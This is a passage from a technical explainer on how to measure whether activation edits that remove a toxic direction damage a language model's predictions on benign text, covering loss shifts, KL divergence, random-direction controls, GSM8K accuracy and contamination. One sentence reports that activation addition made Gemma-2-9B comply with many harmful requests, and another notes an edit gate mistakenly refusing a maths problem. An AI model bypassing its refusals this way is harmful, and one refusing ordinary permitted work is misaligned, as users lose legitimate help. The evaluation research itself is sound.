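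These uncertainties may still be too small, because the program computes them from individual tokens. Tokens in one document share an author, a subject and a vocabulary. If an edit makes "chlorophyll" less likely once, it will probably do so each time the word appears in that document. Suppose each of the 400 documents has 1,000 tokens and the shifts of single tokens have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Treating all 400,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.0005 nats, a fifth of the one based on documents. A correlation of 0.03 between the shifts of two tokens in the same document is enough to cause this difference.

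Statisticians call such data clustered. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. An evaluator can do the same with documents by drawing 400 at random with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty, even for medians and percentiles, whose standard errors have no simple formula.

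A "document" should be a unit of text that is plausibly independent of the others. Ten chapters of one textbook are closer to one document than to ten. For claims about a whole class of edits, the unit is larger. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models but counted 54 independent units, one for each combination of model and corpus.

### What the average hides

An average loss increase of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. That total could come from every token losing about 2% of its probability, which few readers of the model's output would notice. It could also come from the loss rising by 2 nats on each of ten tokens, which cuts their probability to about a seventh of what it was, while the other 990 are unchanged. The second case is much worse if those ten tokens are the technical terms on a textbook page.

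Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others in the average. In the q6_K model, the average probability of the correct token changed by −0.007 percentage points, and the median did not change at all. But the probability fell by at least 6.8 points for 1% of tokens and rose by at least 6.4 for another 1%. According to llama.cpp's documentation, such symmetry indicates noise, while a longer negative tail indicates real deterioration. The more strongly compressed q4_K_M version has a longer negative tail, with the probability falling by at least 19.6 points for 1% of tokens and rising by at least 12.1 for another 1%.

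Editing activations along a meaningful direction may affect some words much more than others. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* added a vector for the topic of weddings to GPT-2-XL's activations and averaged the change in each distinct token's log-probability over about 500,000 tokens of web text. Most changes followed a bell curve, but the tails were heavy, and the words that gained most were mostly about weddings. Removing a toxic direction could similarly raise the loss mainly on the informal or emotional words that the direction promotes.

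It therefore helps to report upper percentiles of the loss shift, such as the 95th and 99th, for both tokens and documents. With 400 documents, only four lie above the 99th percentile, so the 99th is uncertain and the 95th is more reliable. Researchers should also read the worst-affected documents. If these share a subject or style, the average should be broken down by that trait, since a rise of 0.05 nats on half the documents and a fall of 0.05 on the other half average to zero.

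### When the loss stays the same but the predictions move

Because loss depends only on the token that actually came next, an edit can rearrange the rest of the prediction without affecting it. Suppose a text reads "plants absorb light", and after "absorb" the two models give these probabilities:

| Next token | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| light | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| water | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| carbon | 0.1 | 0.4 |

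The loss is 0.693 nats in both cases. The KL divergence between the two predictions registers the change. Averaged over the $n$ positions of a text, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_v p_i(v)\,\ln\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the unedited and edited predictions. In the example it is $0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.416$ nats. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different tokens can't cancel.

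KL divergence measures how much an edit changes the model's predictions, so it is positive even when the edit improves them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) classifies it as a "distance" metric, as opposed to "capability" metrics such as accuracy and perplexity. A safety edit should ideally change nothing on benign text, so a large KL divergence there is a reason to look more closely, even if the loss is steady.

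If the test text is sampled from the unedited model, the expected loss shift equals the KL divergence. Every edit that changes the model's predictions would then appear harmful, even one that makes it better at predicting human writing. This is a reason to measure the loss shift on documents that people wrote.

The same KL divergence can also reflect different amounts of disruption on different texts. Felicio compared KL divergence with the share of positions at which the model's most likely token changes. For a given model and corpus, this share grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and corpora, partly because a few tokens can account for most of the average divergence. The same KL divergence came with fewer changed tokens on GSM8K than on natural text. So a larger KL divergence on novels than on maths doesn't show how much more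 the edit disrupted the model's predictions on novels.

*Total variation* generalizes better across corpora. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token probabilities in the two predictions, which is 0.3 in the example. In Felicio's data, the share of changed top tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Nearly all of this evidence comes from compression and random noise, so it is a reasonable guide to toxic-direction edits but not a direct test. The two measures can still differ at a single token, as in the example, where "light" remains the top token.

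Saving complete predictions for the WikiText-2 test set with llama.cpp takes 37 GiB for Llama 3. Felicio saved space by keeping only the unedited model's 64 most likely tokens at each position and grouping the rest into a single category. The median KL divergence over the full vocabulary was only 0.3% larger than with this shortcut. Running the edited and unedited models side by side and discarding the predictions after each batch avoids having to store them.

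### Choices that change the number

Activation edits differ in which tokens they change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) adds its vectors at every position of both the prompt and the reply. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* adds its vector only at some positions, aligned with the start of the prompt, so the edit affects later tokens only through attention. Developers could also edit only the tokens that the model generates. A weight edit, by contrast, applies at every token.

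The model generates nothing when it is scored on a fixed text, so testing an edit that acts only on replies requires choosing which tokens to treat as the reply. One option is to treat the first half of each document as the user's prompt and the second half as the reply, then apply the edit and measure the loss only on the second half. Editing the whole document would measure a different intervention from the one in use.

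**Loss depends on how much context each token has.** A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so long documents have to be split into windows. Tokens near the start of a window are harder to predict because they have little context. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows the effect with the large version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when each window overlaps the previous one by half and only the new tokens count toward the score. The difference in loss is 0.17 nats, more than eight times the shift in the worked example.

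Using the same windows for both models removes this gap from the comparison. The shift may still depend on window length, since a changed activation can affect the predictions for every later token in the window. A developer whose users paste in whole chapters should test on long windows.

**Chat formatting.** Chat models are trained on text with special markers around each message. A textbook page can be given to the model as plain text, inside a user's message or as the assistant's reply, and the activations and loss will differ. The format should match the expected use, and the loss should be averaged over only the document's tokens. The markers are usually easy to predict, so including them dilutes the average shift. If an edit shifts the loss by an average of 0.02 nats on 150 document tokens and doesn't change it on 50 markers, the average shift over all 200 tokens is 0.015 nats.

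Tokenizer differences matter only when comparing models, because the edit doesn't change how a model splits text. A shift of 0.02 nats per token is 0.005 nats per character for a model whose tokens average four characters, and 0.004 for one whose tokens average five. Dividing each model's total shift by the number of characters in the text makes the shifts comparable.

**Numerical precision.** Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Felicio found that bfloat16 rounds the scores behind the predictions to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, which are larger than a loss shift of 0.02 nats. Much of the rounding error averages out over many tokens. Computing the final scores in 32-bit numbers, as Felicio did for the more sensitive analyses, removes this source of error.

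### Zero-strength and random-direction controls

The simplest control runs the whole measurement with the edit installed but its strength set to zero. For projection one can write

$$h' = h - \lambda\,vv^\top h$$

so that $\lambda = 1$ is the full edit and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the activation alone. The loss shift at $\lambda = 0$ should be zero. If it isn't, something other than the edit differs between the two runs.

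Such differences can look statistically convincing. When llama.cpp's developers compared Llama 3 8B in two 16-bit formats, the loss differed by 0.0004 nats, almost five times the estimated uncertainty. Rounding the saved reference predictions produced a KL divergence of 0.00055 by itself. Both values are far below 0.02, but they would matter to someone who claims that an edit does not worsen the model's predictions at all.

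Removing random directions tests whether the rise in loss is specific to the toxic direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical information from the language model BERT and compared the damage with that from removing an equal number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this comparison with several removal methods. One method deleted 779 directions to remove information about how words depend on one another, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. Deleting 779 random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so the first drop couldn't show that BERT relied on the grammatical information. The choice of directions did matter when another method deleted only 41, found from differences of averages,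 because accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random directions.

An equal number of directions doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, though. Take an activation of length 64 in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Its component along a random direction is typically about $64/\sqrt{1024} = 2$. If its component along the toxic direction is 6, projection moves it three times as far as the random control does. With equal curvature, the second-order cost would be nine times as large for this reason alone. A fairer control moves each activation along a random unit vector $r$ by the distance that the toxic edit would have moved it:

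$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,r$$

The choice of $r$ also matters, because directions drawn uniformly from the whole space mostly miss those that real text uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, shifted activations in the middle of GPT-2 small by equal distances over about 2 million tokens of web text. Shifts in uniformly random directions changed the predictions less than shifts along the difference between two random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones. Using two real activations instead had almost the same effect as using these random ones.

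Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a list of features. Their errors had earlier seemed abnormally damaging compared with uniformly random shifts of equal length. Compared with the new, better baselines, the errors were much less unusual, although the comparison varied between layers.

If removing a toxic direction raises loss on benign text more than uniformly random shifts do, but no more than matched shifts do, the model uses that direction on benign text about as much as other directions it uses there. If removing it raises loss more than both kinds of control, the direction is unusually important for benign text. Each control needs many draws, because with only 20 random directions, an edit that is no different from them would still raise loss the most about 5% of the time.

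Random directions are also useful when the outcome isn't loss. Ong and colleagues had a judge model score 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, while the median statistically significant side effect of a real steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25.

### Reversing the sign

Measuring the loss shift for both an edit and its reverse separates the first-order and second-order terms of the Taylor expansion. If adding $\alpha v$ changes the loss by $a\alpha + b\alpha^2$, then adding $-\alpha v$ changes it by $-a\alpha + b\alpha^2$. The average of the two shifts is the second-order term, and half their difference is the first-order term. Suppose the detoxifying edit raises the loss on maths problems by 0.03 nats and the reverse edit raises it by 0.01. The second-order term is then 0.02 nats, and the first-order term adds 0.01 in the detoxifying direction.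 For projection, the reverse edit is $\lambda = -1$, which doubles the component instead of deleting it. This method works only for edits small enough for the expansion to be accurate.

The reversed edit is most informative when one also measures toxicity. If the direction controls toxicity, removing it should lower toxicity and adding it should raise toxicity. If both lower it, they may do so by disrupting the model's output in general, because gibberish seldom contains recognisable insults.

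Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, found this pattern in ProGen2, a model that generates sequences of amino acids instead of words. Here, "toxic" refers to proteins that act as toxins. They computed a toxic direction as a difference of averages, then either added it or projected it out. For each condition, they generated 300 sequences, kept the 200 to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and counted how many of those a classifier labelled toxic.

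When Fernández Burda and colleagues edited all layers, adding and removing the direction both greatly reduced the share of toxic sequences. When they edited one layer at a time, only the last two layers, 26 and 27, behaved as expected: adding the direction raised toxicity above the unedited level, and removing it lowered toxicity. Across most layers, both edits also made the sequences less like natural proteins and less likely to fold into a stable structure, according to two computed measures of quality. They conclude that the edits disrupted generation as a whole.

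The pattern appeared even though the researchers had discarded the least probable third of the sequences to exclude implausible ones. Linear classifiers also detected toxicity well from the activations, especially in the middle and later layers, so detecting a direction did not guarantee control over toxicity. The toxicity labels came from a classifier, not laboratory tests, and that classifier may be unreliable on damaged sequences. Text classifiers may have the same weakness, which fits the explanation. The result doesn't show that edits to ordinary language models work by disruption, but a lower toxicity score cannot rule this out.

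### Two meanings of "perplexity"

Papers on detoxification use "perplexity" for two measurements. The first is the edited model's perplexity on a fixed text, as in the procedure above. The second is a separate scoring model's perplexity on text that the edited model wrote. Researchers use the second to measure fluency, and a high value means that the scoring model assigned low probabilities to the tokens in that text.

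*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports measurements on both existing and generated text. For the wedding vector, the researchers measured how well the edited GPT-2-XL predicted existing web sentences. For detoxification, they let an edited Llama model continue prompts and used Llama-3.1-8B to score the continuations for "disfluency". Disfluency rose from 16.0 to 20.4 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 19.3 to 48.0 on prompts from /pol/, a message board. The first rise equals 0.24 nats, but it doesn't measure the loss shift on benign text, because the prompts came from a toxicity test and the edited and unedited models wrote different continuations, so their tokens can't be paired.

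The perplexity of a model's output can even fall as the edit does more damage to its predictions of other text, because short, repetitive sentences are easy to predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scored edited responses with the unedited model, which was instructed to show the desired trait. For two of its three methods, the loss was lowest near the edit strength that worked best. This loss measures how well the instructed model predicts the responses, not how well the edited model would predict a textbook.

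## GSM8K as text and as a test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, each with a written solution. Researchers can use it to check an edited model by measuring the loss on the written solutions, as on any other benign text, or by having the model write its own solutions and counting how many reach the right answer. An edit may greatly reduce the number of correct answers while barely changing the loss, or raise the loss without reducing the number of correct answers.

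*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI researchers built GSM8K. Contractors wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and explained the solutions in their own words. Other contractors then solved every problem, and the researchers fixed or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a later check on a smaller sample, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so even a perfect solver might not score much above 98%. The copy on Hugging Face has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

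In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6 each.

### What the loss on a solution measures

To measure the loss, an evaluator gives the model a problem followed by its reference solution and scores the solution's tokens. Many of these tokens are easy to predict. Words such as "cookies" and "people" come from the problem, and phrases such as "for a total of" recur across solutions. Numbers from the problem are fairly easy too, since the model only has to pick the right one. Tokens that determine an operation or give the result of a calculation are hard.

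The original files contain even more predictable text. Cobbe and colleagues added calculator annotations, which let a program do the arithmetic for the model. Each annotation repeats the calculation before it inside double angle brackets, so the cookie problem's solution includes "4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8". Only the first 8 requires arithmetic, and the model can copy the second 4, 2 and 8 from a few tokens earlier. OpenAI's instructions for the dataset explain how to delete the annotations. Evaluators should say whether they did, because the annotations change the average loss.

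A token with a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 nats. If an edit doubles the model's chance of getting it wrong, the loss rises by only 0.001. Averaging over a whole solution therefore mixes a few informative tokens with many whose loss would barely change under moderate damage. It helps to report the loss shift separately for computed results, which in solutions without annotations are mostly the first numbers after an equals sign.

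### How a small loss shift can cost many answers

Call a token *critical* if getting it wrong would change the final answer. Take a solution of 150 tokens, 40 of them critical, and a model that gets each critical token right with a probability of 0.995. If an edit lowers this probability to 0.990, the share of solutions that survive falls from 82% to 67%:

$$0.995^{40} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.990^{40} \approx 0.67$$

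The loss rises by only about 0.005 nats at each critical token, or 0.2 nats over the whole solution. Averaged over 150 tokens, that is 0.0013 nats per token, a 0.13% increase in perplexity. In the earlier example with 400 documents, the average loss shift had a standard error of 0.0025 nats, so that measurement could easily have missed an edit that lowers accuracy by 15 points.

The calculation assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, that all critical tokens are equally hard, and that a single error makes the answer wrong.

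Cobbe and colleagues made a similar assumption about errors in 2021, writing that models had no mechanism for correcting their own mistakes. Many newer models check their work and start again when something looks wrong. If the model in the example repaired half its errors, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. The edit might also weaken the checking and so lower accuracy further.

Errors also tend to cluster in hard problems. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on four fifths of the problems and has a 0.975 probability of getting each critical token right on the rest. The average probability is still 0.995, but 87% of solutions are correct. Doubling the error rate on the hard problems lowers this to 83%, a loss of about 5 points instead of 15.

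The example assumes that the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, so a fall in the right token's probability from 0.995 to 0.990 changes nothing. The answer changes only if a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one. Small shifts can cause this at tokens where the two probabilities were already close, and the average loss gives little information about how many such tokens there are.

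### When the loss rises and accuracy holds

The reference solution is one of many correct ways to write the answer. If editing shifts a model's probability from the contractor's "she splits the 96 cookies equally" to "divide 96 by 16", its loss rises even though its arithmetic is just as good. If the loss on each of 15 wording tokens rises by 0.4 nats, the average loss on a 150-token solution rises by 0.04 nats, 30 times as much as in the example where accuracy fell by 15 points.

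Removing a toxic direction could plausibly have this effect. Duan and colleagues' token lists suggest that toxic directions overlap with informal speech, and the contractors who wrote the GSM8K solutions used their own styles, some of them casual.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems for 100 passes. Its loss on the test solutions soon began to worsen, but the share of test problems it solved in one attempt kept rising almost throughout. Loss and accuracy can diverge because loss rises sharply when the model gives a low probability to the contractor's wording, while accuracy under greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first.

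The higher loss was still a sign of a real change, one that a test with a single attempt per problem couldn't reveal. When Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 varied solutions to each problem, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell sharply as training went on. They attribute this fall to overconfidence, which left the model's solutions with too little variety.

### Scoring the model's own solutions

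One problem with measuring accuracy is that the score depends on how the scoring program finds the final answer. Strict extraction accepts only an answer in the expected format, while flexible extraction accepts other formats and may simply take the last number in the text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both to GSM8K. If an edit lowers the strict score but not the flexible one, it has probably changed how the model presents its answers, not its calculations.

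*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that models can get full credit for faulty reasoning. For instance, two mistakes may cancel and leave the final number correct. An edit could therefore make the written explanations worse without lowering the score.

The number of problems also limits precision. If a model solves a share $p$ of $N$ problems, the standard error of its accuracy is

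$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 80% accuracy this is 1.1 percentage points for the full test set of 1,319 problems and 4 points for a sample of 100.

### Counting problems lost and gained

As with loss, pairing the two models' results item by item gives a more precise comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to compressed models, and it works equally well for edited ones. The evaluator counts the problems that only the unedited model solves ($b$, the losses) and those that only the edited model solves ($c$, the gains). Problems that both models solve or both fail don't affect the difference in accuracy, which is $(b-c)/N$.

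If the edit has no effect on accuracy, each changed problem is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The evaluator can then calculate the probability that chance alone would produce at least $b$ losses among the $b+c$ changed problems. Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test.

Suppose, for example, that an unedited model solves 1,055 of the 1,319 problems and the edited model solves 1,029, so accuracy falls from 80.0% to 78.0%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference, so the fall looks like noise. But if the evaluator compares the models problem by problem and finds 66 losses and 40 gains, the standard error is about $\sqrt{66+40}/1319$, or 0.8 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, 66 or more of the 106 changes would be losses less than 1% of the time, so the comparison provides good evidence of damage.

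The test also shows how large a decline GSM8K can detect. If 8% of problems change outcome, as in the example, accuracy has to fall by about 1.9 points for the test to detect it four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 problems, it has to fall by about 7 points. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator set the largest acceptable decline in advance and can rule out anything larger.

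Some answers change between runs even without an edit. Kübler and colleagues explain that the hardware, the software and the way requests are batched all affect how a computer rounds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change the rest of a long solution. They cite a study of reasoning models in which accuracy differed by up to 9% for these reasons. Running the test with the edit at zero strength measures how often answers change without the edit's influence.

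Reading the model's answers to the problems it no longer solves after the edit helps identify the cause. The model may have made arithmetic mistakes, stopped before giving an answer, or refused. A refusal could happen if a gate (a rule that decides when to apply an edit) mistakes a maths problem for a malicious prompt.

### Which abilities fail first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, looked for a general pattern in what damaged models lose. They took eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and damaged their weights with four random methods (adding noise, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers) and three compression methods (Wanda and SparseGPT, which delete weights, and GPTQ, which rounds them). At each level of damage, the models answered 16 kinds of short question,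 such as sums, capital cities and school science. Each question came in four formats: choosing among candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a template, or writing it twice.

The tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between failure orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for compression and random damage. Tasks with a small *answer margin*, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong candidate, tended to fail first. In most models, this margin predicted the order better than the undamaged model's accuracy did. Sums also became more fragile with each extra number to add, as expected if errors compound.

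According to Wang and Bagci, a damaged model keeps a fraction $e^{-nh}$ of its above-chance score on a task, where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the task's fragility. In an exploratory analysis, $n$ was roughly proportional to one over the square of the task's margin. Halving the margin would then make a task about four times as fragile, so damage that leaves one task with 90% of its above-chance score would leave another with half the margin with about $0.9^4$, or 66%.

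Wang and Bagci found that models lost the ability to write an answer before they lost the ability to choose one. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. Much of the eightfold figure came from broken formatting around correct answers. When they ignored formatting and counted only whether the right answer appeared, writing the bare answer was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it.

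This order did not hold for long answers. In four models, the researchers tested GSM8K with written reasoning, along with coding, instruction following and function calling (writing commands for other software). They had predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would rank about the same under noise and under Wanda, but only 10 did. GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models, so short-answer tests can't replace a direct test of multi-step maths.

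Measuring the rise in loss on a text could not replace testing the model's answers. Wang and Bagci used seven models to fit a relationship between the rise in loss on a fixed text and the share of short answers lost, then applied it to an eighth. Its predictions were worse than assuming the same average damage for every model ($R^2 = -0.88$). Loss may still track damage within a single model, but a limit on the rise in loss that is safe for one model may be wrong for another.

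All this damage was to weights, and none of it targeted a concept. The argument about margins should also hold for activation edits, because an answer stays the same as long as its margin is larger than the disturbance. But removing a toxic direction moves every activation along the same few directions, which may disturb some tasks much more than others, so abilities could fail in a different order.

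Activation edits can lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain activation addition strong enough to make Gemma-2-9B comply with 30–40% of harmful requests also reduced its benchmark performance by 10–20%.

A developer who tests an edit only on multiple-choice questions could miss serious damage. In an experiment included in Wang and Bagci's review of earlier work, removing a fifth of a model's layers cut GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 10.6%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, held steady. MMLU accuracy also held steady when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so the answer format alone doesn't explain the gap. GSM8K's extra arithmetic steps probably matter too.

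Raw scores can also exaggerate how fragile GSM8K performance is. Guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and almost nothing on GSM8K, so a multiple-choice score has less room to fall. In a study of long prompts, Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, but as a share of its original score above chance, it lost 48% on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. Comparisons between the two kinds of test should correct for chance in this way.

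### Saturation and memorised problems

GSM8K is now easy for many models. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, December 2023) reported that the smallest model to have exceeded 80% had 34 billion parameters. Much smaller models now exceed 80% before any chat training. *Think Twice* (2026) reports 83.2% for Qwen3 8B and 86.2% for Qwen3.5 9B, and the best of seven somewhat larger base models in *No Second Run* (2026) scored 92.8%. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports 92% to 100% for five chat and reasoning models, but on only 50 problems, so a model that solved them all could still have a true accuracy of 94%.

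*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) calls GSM8K a "saturated legacy benchmark" with little power to separate leading models. Saturation is less of a problem for testing an edit, because a high score has plenty of room to fall. But it makes the test less sensitive to mild damage, because a strong model solves most of the problems by a comfortable margin and its answers to them won't change. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing such problems from tests for damage, since they lengthen the test without adding information.

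Models may also have seen the test problems during training, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems written to check for this and matched to GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and the gap tended to be larger for models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability. This is consistent with memorisation, but the new problems could also be harder in some way that the matching missed.

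*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests for memorisation by checking whether other examples from the same dataset make a text easier for a model to predict. Such examples usually help with unfamiliar text, so if they make a text harder to predict, the model may have memorised it. They made 21% of GSM8K samples harder to predict for Gemma-2-2B and 78% for Falcon3-3B, but none in a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models had memorised the original text. The comparison between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because examples that show how a new operator works would help any model.

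Memorised test problems can make an edit seem more or less harmful than it is. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data that included the test problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Later training on the MATH training set could lower test accuracy by overwriting the memorised problems. If an edit disrupts recall in the same way, the GSM8K score will fall even if the model calculates as well as before. The score could also hide a loss of ability, because a model might go on reciting answers that it could no longer work out.

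### Rewritten and harder tests

Running the edited and unedited models on rewritten problems as well helps separate these cases. If accuracy falls on GSM8K but not on the rewritten problems, lost recall is a likely explanation. If it falls equally on both, the edit has probably damaged the ability itself.

Several rewritten versions of GSM8K exist. GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new names and numbers. GSM-Plus, as *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes it, makes slight changes to the problems, such as adding a statement or asking for a different quantity. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewords every question in the test set but keeps the numbers and answers.

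GSM-Symbolic became known for the claim that models do consistently worse on its variants and so lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder.

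The larger numbers matter much less when testing an edit, because the original and edited models are tested on the same variants. But the 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so the evaluator should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole problems, as Długosz and colleagues do. Resampling whole documents does the same for loss.

Harder tests have more problems near the limit of a strong model's ability, but memorisation affects them too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, it accurately completed more than half of the questions.

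Recent competitions avoid most of this risk but can be too hard. In *Think Twice*, neither Qwen3 8B nor Qwen3.5 9B scored above about 6% on AIME 2026 or HMMT February 2026, two competitions with around 30 problems each. Scores that low have almost no room to fall, so these tests could not reveal damage to either model. The most useful test for detecting damage has many problems that the unedited model only just manages to solve.

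## Textbooks and books as benign text

GSM8K solutions are short, use a small vocabulary and contain little besides arithmetic. Textbooks and novels also test whether an edited model can recall rare facts, use technical terms and follow different styles of writing. For example, predicting a sentence in an anatomy chapter may depend on which nerve serves a muscle, and predicting one in a novel may depend on who is speaking and whether that person is joking.

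An evaluator can also use long texts to test how well a model uses distant context, by scoring the same page with and without the chapter before it. Suppose the chapter lowers the unedited model's loss on the page from 2.50 to 2.30 nats, but lowers the edited model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.37. The edit then raises the loss by 0.02 nats without the chapter and by 0.07 with it, so most of the damage is to the model's use of the chapter.

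### Four kinds of long text

| Corpus | Origin | Size | Licence | In training data? | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStax | Textbooks by academics | Dozens of books | Creative Commons, terms vary by book | Likely | Teaching |
| Cosmopedia | Textbook-style text written by the model Mixtral | About 25 billion tokens | Apache 2.0 | Likely for some small models | Training |
| PG-19 | Project Gutenberg books from before 1919 | About 28,000 books | Public domain in the US | Very likely | Tests of long context |
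| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia's "good" and "featured" articles | About 100 million tokens | Creative Commons | Very likely | Standard perplexity check |

Most studies of toxicity edits use encyclopedia text. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) measures perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and *Redefining Experts*, by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, uses a fixed snapshot of English Wikipedia. *LinEAS* (2025) also reports perplexity on Wikipedia text, as do Dixon and colleagues. Sharing a source makes results easier to compare, but single sentences can't test long-range context, and Wikipedia has little dialogue or informal prose. The WikiText-103 test set has only 60 articles. If the loss shift has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across articles, the standard error of the average is 0.0065 nats.

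Synthetic textbooks are a poor substitute for real ones, partly because the loss shift is best measured on human writing. Model-written text also tends to be predictable and to avoid offensive subjects.

Public-domain books have more varied subjects and styles, but their language is old. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied samples from Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of mostly books and periodicals. Most of its texts date from the 18th and 19th centuries, and many contain characters misread during scanning. A change in loss on a misread word is a poor measure of how well the model predicts English.

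A model has probably seen much of this material in training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists books as 16% of GPT-3's training data and 4.5% of LLaMA's, and Wikipedia as 3% and 4.5%. GPT-2 learned only from web pages. As with memorised maths problems, an edit that disrupts recall may harm performance more on a famous novel than on unfamiliar fiction. Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data was collected are a useful comparison.

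### How much benign text uses a toxic direction

Books and academic papers can contain much that toxicity detectors flag. Longpre and colleagues scored documents from the Pile, a training collection with 22 sources, and found that books were its most toxic domain, though also high-quality text. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a search for words associated with toxicity matched peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, more often than any of the web collections.

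Much of the content rated toxic in older books is violent. Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 rate about 2 million public-domain passages from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of discrimination. Passages scored above 0 most often on violence, and generally less than 5% did so on each kind of discrimination. The model was very sensitive to any description of violent events, so many of the passages it rated as violent may simply have described a war.

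Fiction may be close to a toxic direction partly because of what its characters say. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o's activations. One feature, called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Others responded to sarcasm and conflict in fiction. The toxic persona feature responded very little to ordinary instruction prompts, so a test on such prompts could miss the damage done by removing its direction.

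These findings suggest that an algebra chapter hardly activates a toxic direction, while a chapter on anatomy, slavery or war, or a novel's dialogue, may activate it strongly, though this needs checking for each model and direction. Editing activations can also worsen predictions on encyclopedia text. *Representation Surgery* (2024) describes an edit that changes the mean and covariance of toxic activations to match those of non-toxic ones. When the researchers applied it to all activations instead of only those they had classed as toxic, perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) rose from 22.6 to 54.0.

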